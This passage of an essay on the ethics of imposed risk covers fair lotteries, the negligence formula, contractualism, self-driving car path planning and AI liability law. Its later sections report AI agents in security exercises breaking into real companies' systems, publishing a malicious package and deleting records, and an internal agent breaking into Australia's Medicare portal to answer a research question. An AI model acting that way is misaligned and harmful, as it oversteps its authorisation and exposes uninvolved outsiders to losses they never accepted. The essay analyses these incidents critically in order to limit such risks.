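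The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with 200 certain deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he would give priority to preventing the larger disaster, because losing two-thirds of the US population would be more than a million times worse than losing 200 people. Fleurbaey suspects that such intuitions come from worrying about later generations. If the planner already counts everyone a disaster would affect, including people not yet born, there is no reason to give its size extra weight.

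### When a planner can favour lotteries

Bradley and Stefánsson ask which combinations of risk attitudes let a planner who respects ex ante Pareto favour tossing the coin over giving Tom the dose. Let c be the sure benefit that each patient finds as good as an even chance of the dose. Let e be the equal benefit that the planner finds as good as one patient getting everything and the other nothing. Ex ante Pareto implies that the toss is as good as giving each patient c. Giving Tom the dose is as good as giving each patient e. So the planner favours the toss only if c is greater than e, which means the planner is more averse to inequality than the patients are to risk.

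If the full benefit of the dose counts as 1, e is 0.25 under the square-root formula. Risk-neutral patients have c = 0.5, so the planner tosses the coin. Patients with the risk function r(p) = p² have c = 0.25, so the planner is indifferent. If the patients are even more cautious, the planner picks one of them without tossing the coin.

Bradley and Stefánsson doubt that Buchak's theory can explain why lotteries are fair, since nothing guarantees that planners dislike inequality more than patients dislike risk. When the patients' attitudes are unknown, Buchak's cautious default sets these two aversions equal, so the planner has no reason to hold a lottery.

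People's tendency to overweight small probabilities leads to odd results if the planner adds up what each person's chance is worth to them. By l'Haridon and Vieider's worldwide estimates for monetary gains, two even chances at a dose are worth 0.97 of a dose in total, and three one-in-three chances are worth 1.15, so the planner would hold a lottery for three patients but not for two.

Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to treat chances as goods with diminishing value, so that going from no chance to an even chance matters more than going from an even chance to certainty. If an even chance of getting a dose is worth 0.6 of a certain dose, two even chances are worth 1.2, so tossing a coin between two patients is better than simply giving the dose to one of them, even if the planner doesn't care about equality. They argue that this view also explains why people avoid gambles with unknown probabilities.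 But the view could lead a planner to give the more daring patient better odds. They recommend equal odds in practice, because planners rarely know enough about people's attitudes and biased lotteries would encourage people to become less cautious.

### What people prefer in surveys

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed surveys that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Of the 19 results they list, 13 suggest that people accept policies with a higher chance of many deaths, three suggest that people avoid such policies, and three are mixed. In one survey of 222 people, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20% thought the single accident would be worse.

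Some of these results may show a concern for equal treatment instead. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% chance of dying. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% chance and the southerners with 15%. All but one person chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as accepting catastrophe, because equal doses spread the number of deaths more widely. But equal doses raise the standard deviation only from 2.96 deaths to 3.00, which can hardly have influenced anyone. Respondents' choices also almost perfectly matched their views about which option was fairer.

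Researchers have asked people nearly the same question and got opposite answers. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked whether it is better for one unidentified person in a group of 100 to die for certain or for all 100 to face independent 1% risks of death. Rheinberger and Treich report that 100 of 118 people chose the certain death, but when Keller and Sarin repeated the test, 42 of 53 chose the shared risk.

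People's choices also depend on how the options are worded. In a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% chose to save 200 for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Experiments with real money avoid some of these problems, and many participants in them chose to give others equal chances. But one team found that neither a preference for equal chances nor a preference for equal results could explain people's choices on its own.

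### What an allocation system would do

Software that adds up expected utilities would rank all three options for Rosa and Tom equally, so its choice would depend on how it breaks ties. If it took patients in database order, it would always favour whoever registered first. A dispatch system that settled ties by district would likewise always favour the district higher on its list. The average number of deaths would look normal in both cases, so designers would have to check separately for this pattern.

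A system that equalised prospects would toss a coin or split the dose. It should record each draw so that nobody can demand another. It would also give up some lives for fairness. For example, if the antidote always worked for Tom but only 90% of the time for Rosa, software that adds up expected utilities would treat Tom. The square-root formula for prospects would still favour the coin toss, scoring it 1.38 against 1 for treating Tom.

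A system that equalised outcomes using Fleurbaey's method and the square-root formula would split the dose whenever half a dose had more than a 25% chance of working. A public hospital could defend this by citing its concern for whoever would end up worst off. An assistant working for both patients would find it harder to defend, because both would ask it to toss the coin if that chance were below 50%.

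A system that avoided large death tolls would never split the dose if it looked at one hospital at a time. But a health ministry that looked at many hospitals with unrelated poisonings would have little reason to forbid splitting, because the total number of deaths would stay close to its average.

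## Risks that an agent imposes on people it does not serve

The hospital's allocation system was meant to serve both Rosa and Tom. Many agents also endanger third parties, people who bear a risk from an agent's action but are not its principals. Suppose a user who likes taking chances tells an AI agent to change some software without testing it, and the change might crash another company's booking site. Even if the agent matches its user's risk attitude perfectly, it exposes the site's owner to a risk the owner never agreed to take.

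### Why the principal's attitude has no authority over outsiders

The arguments for deferring to someone's risk attitude apply only to that person's own affairs. A user's attitude may help determine which gambles are good for the user, but not which are good for the site's owner. Respecting the user's autonomy means letting them control their own life, which does not include the owner's business.

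Caution on a user's behalf can also endanger outsiders. A self-driving car that moves away from an oncoming lorry makes its passenger safer but may pass closer to a cyclist. Making an agent more cautious therefore protects outsiders only if the agent also takes their losses into account.

Some harms to outsiders become serious only when many users make the same choice. Thoma gives the example of emissions from self-driving cars, which a rule requiring fuel-efficient driving could limit.

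Outsiders can't have a veto over every risk, however, because then nobody could drive a car or light a stove. So an agent needs some test of which risks it may impose without asking.

### Balancing costs against expected harm

The best-known legal test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is due if its cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the harm, L:

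B < P × L

Suppose the untested change has a 1% chance of crashing the booking site, which would cost its owner £200,000. The expected harm is £2,000. A test costs £500 and lowers the chance to 0.2%, which reduces the expected harm by £1,600, so the formula requires the test. A full review by an engineer costs another £600 and removes the remaining risk, but the formula does not require it because it reduces the expected harm by only £400.

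The negligence formula is risk-neutral in money, so its result does not depend on the risk attitude of either the owner or the user. An owner with the risk function r(p) = p² would find the remaining 0.2% chance of loss as bad as losing £799 for certain, and would want the £600 review. A bold user with r(p) = √p would find the same risk only as bad as losing £200. A test that deferred to the owner, who bears the risk, would require the review.

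One objection is that the formula can leave the loss with someone who gained nothing from the risk. If the site crashes despite the test, nobody was negligent, and the owner gets no compensation. Strict liability, which makes whoever created the risk pay even if they took every reasonable precaution, would fix this. It would not lead to more precautions in this example, because paying £400 on average is still cheaper than a £600 review.

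Another objection is that balancing allows many small benefits to outweigh a death. Suppose a faster setting for delivery robots saves ten million customers 50p each and is expected to kill one pedestrian. If officials value preventing a death at £2.5 million, balancing justifies the faster setting because it saves £5 million in total. Many people think no number of 50p savings could justify that.

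### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, does not add up benefits across people. It holds that an action is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Each person's complaint is considered separately, so ten million complaints about 50p cannot combine to outweigh one complaint about a death.

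Contractualists disagree about whether the pedestrian's complaint is about the death or only the small chance of it. An ex post test considers the death, because somebody will die. But the same reasoning seems to forbid ordinary driving, which also kills some people for the convenience of others. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualist principles tend either to bring back aggregation under another name or to forbid far too much everyday conduct.

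*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends an ex ante test, which compares people's prospects. Frick imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About 1,000 children will die if they all get the second vaccine, but it gives every child the better prospect, so Frick thinks it can be justified to each of them.

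Unlike the children, who get both the risk and the benefit, the owner of the booking site gets only the risk, so an ex ante test has to compare the owner's complaint with the user's. If the test discounts the owner's loss by its probability, it compares an expected loss of £400 with the £600 cost of the review, as the negligence formula does. The test still differs from cost-benefit analysis when many people are involved, because it does not add up their complaints.

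Refusing to add up different people's complaints causes another problem. Suppose an agent running a city's emergency services can either save one worker who is certain to die or remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death from each of a million residents. Protecting the residents saves ten lives on average. But the worker's complaint is far stronger than any one resident's, so the ex ante test favours saving the worker. Francis objects that this gives far too much priority to victims who can be identified in advance, and argues that we should sometimes prevent the widespread small risk instead. Francis also rejects the ex post view, arguing that it does not respect the separateness of persons. Zameska discusses the principle that equal statistical losses should be treated equally, which some philosophers think ex post contractualists should accept.

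Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* combines the two tests by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with. A cyclist who rides among dangerous cars for years without being hit would then have a complaint, though a weaker one than a cyclist who is hit. Applying this view to an agent would require a way to compare the two complaints.

### Capping risk at the population's average attitude

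The philosopher Tobey Scharding proposes a contractualist test that permits only risks below the population's average risk preference. Dietrich also uses an average attitude, but to rank all of society's options rather than to set a limit.

Suppose a new delivery service brings everyone the same benefit. A third of the population would accept a yearly risk of death of up to 1 in a million in return, another third would accept up to 2 in a million, and the rest would accept up to 30 in a million. The average is 11 in a million, so a rule based on the average would allow a service with a risk of 5 in a million, although two-thirds of the population would refuse it.

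Using the median, here 2 in a million, would stop a bold minority from raising the limit so much. But anyone more cautious than the median could still object to other people's boldness determining the danger they face. The site's owner has much the same complaint about the user. A cap set by the most cautious person would avoid this objection but forbid almost everything. The proposal also needs a good measure of average risk preference, and different ways of measuring it give different answers.

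### How a self-driving car divides risk

Self-driving cars make these choices constantly, since moving a little to one side can make a passenger safer and a cyclist less safe. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) describes software that calculates the risk to every road user for each path the car could follow. It multiplies each person's estimated chance of a collision by the estimated harm to them, which depends on factors such as speed and mass.

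The software then scores the paths, favouring a low total risk, a low risk for whoever is worst off and similar risks for everyone. It also takes into account who is responsible for the danger, and sets a maximum acceptable risk. These principles can conflict, as the following invented example shows. The figures are expected serious injuries per million manoeuvres.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Total |
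|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Pass wide, near the pedestrian | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Pass slowly between them | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

A car that protected only its passenger would pass close to the cyclist, and one that minimised total risk would pass wide. One that protected whoever was worst off would pass slowly, because nobody's risk would then exceed 4. Equality is also a reason to pass slowly, but a car that only equalised risk would choose a risk of 5 for everybody over risks of 4, 3 and 3, even though this would be worse for everybody.

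Combining the principles requires somebody to choose how much weight each one gets. Suppose the car scores each option by adding the total risk to k times the highest individual risk, then picks the option with the lower score. With k = 1, passing wide scores 13 and passing slowly scores 14, so the car passes wide. With k = 3, the scores are 23 and 22, so it passes slowly.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their principles in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and found that the choice of principle affected how risk was divided among road users. The simulations can't show how many injuries the software would cause or prevent on real roads, where estimates of collisions and harm may be wrong.

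Minimising harm can also penalise people for protecting themselves. If the car must steer toward one of two cyclists and is equally likely to hit whichever it chooses, the expected harm is lower if it steers toward the one wearing a helmet. In 2017 a German government ethics commission ruled out some distinctions of this kind, forbidding choices between potential victims by age, sex or physical condition. It also said that people who take part in creating the risks of travel must not sacrifice those who don't, which gives bystanders more protection than minimising total risk would.

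### What people say they would accept

People's views about self-driving cars depend on whether they imagine themselves inside one. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that 76% of participants in one American survey thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants preferred to buy cars that protected their passengers. When they rated their likelihood of buying a self-driving car from 0 to 100, the median was 59 without a law requiring such sacrifices and 21 with one.

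Those questions described deaths that were certain to happen, a situation real cars almost never face. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) instead asked a representative sample of Germans to position a car in everyday traffic. Participants were willing to take some risk themselves to make other road users safer. The conflict between passengers and outsiders may therefore be milder when the choice is between small risks.

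Even so, people care about more than minimizing expected harm. In *How should autonomous cars drive?* (2019), Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues asked participants whether a car should brake in its lane or swerve when either could lead to a collision. Many considered staying in lane a reasonable default even when swerving had a lower expected loss. They also judged the car less harshly for a collision if it had stayed in lane. This matches Thoma's guess about drivers, but a survey of public opinion can't show that the person the car hits has no complaint.

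### Models that broke into real systems during tests

AI agents exposed outsiders to risks in 2026. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises, and it later found a fourth incident. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

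The organisations that bore the risk had no part in the exercises. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. After investigating further, it concluded that the models had also shown biased reasoning and acted recklessly. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed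 the company was in scope for the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

These attacks would have failed every test for imposed risk. Suppose a model is 90% sure that it is in a simulation, and that a real attack would cost the target £1 million. The expected harm is £100,000, whereas the model would lose almost nothing by stopping to check. A model with a moderate attitude to risk can therefore still be dangerous if it underestimates the chance that anyone will be hurt or gives outsiders' losses no weight.

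In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic says that these rates may not carry over to the real world, and has given the evaluation group METR access to investigate independently. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

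### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, somebody at OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything.

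The people at risk learned about the breach late. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August but did not email the agency responsible until 10 September. The agency's staff noticed the email a day later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response.

An agent broke into a health system to answer a research question. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His judgement is in effect ex ante, since the small amount of harm that followed doesn't make the break-in a reasonable risk to have taken.

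The Australian government ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, as CNA reported in *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). In November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could fine companies. Companies would have to manage serious risks, keep security controls in place during development and after release, and quickly report misaligned behaviour to the government. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

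### Who is liable

An AI agent is not a legal person, so an injured outsider has to claim against people or companies. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn of "responsibility gaps", in which an agent causes harm and nobody can be held accountable. Courts and legislatures have closed some of these gaps. A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

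Users are generally liable if they were negligent in instructing or supervising an agent. Deployers, the companies that offer an agent to the public or use it in their business, are liable for their own negligence and often for what the agent tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Developers can be liable for negligence or for selling a defective product.

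Several parties may share the blame when an agent harms someone it does not serve. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a crash in which a Tesla using the company's driver-assistance system killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside a parked car. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

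Lawmakers in Europe are moving more of the liability to companies. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. An injured person must show that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will generally protect the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The company behind the self-driving system will be responsible instead. The car's insurer will pay injured people and can then seek the money from whoever was at fault.

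The law still has gaps. The EU directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses or claims by companies. Purely financial losses often can't be recovered under negligence law in Britain and the United States either, so the booking site's owner might get nothing. Laws against hacking usually apply only if a person intended the break-in or knew it was unauthorised, and there may be no such person when an agent breaks in on its own.

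### Proposals to limit the risks

A review commissioned by the Australian government suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" harm. A company would commit it if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone intended the harm. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider such reforms. "Reasonable steps" would still need a definition, and the negligence formula is one candidate.

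The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for some harms from advanced AI, along with punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a much larger one was possible. Ordinary damages can't deter a company from risking a disaster that it could never pay for. Suppose a release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing £100 billion of harm, and the developer could pay at most £1 billion. The expected harm is £10 million, but the developer expects to pay only £100,000. Punitive damages after smaller accidents would make the developer pay for more of the risk while it still had the money. The weakness is that courts would have to estimate the size of disasters that never happened.

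Developers could also build the limit into the agent by letting users set its attitude to their own losses but not to anyone else's. The agent in the first example would then test its change no matter how much risk its user would accept, but it could take bigger risks with the user's own files. The Opus 4.7 results suggest that the agent should also have to confirm it has permission before it touches a system its user doesn't own. A limit on each action would not be enough for a widely used agent, because copies that share an error could harm many outsiders at once.
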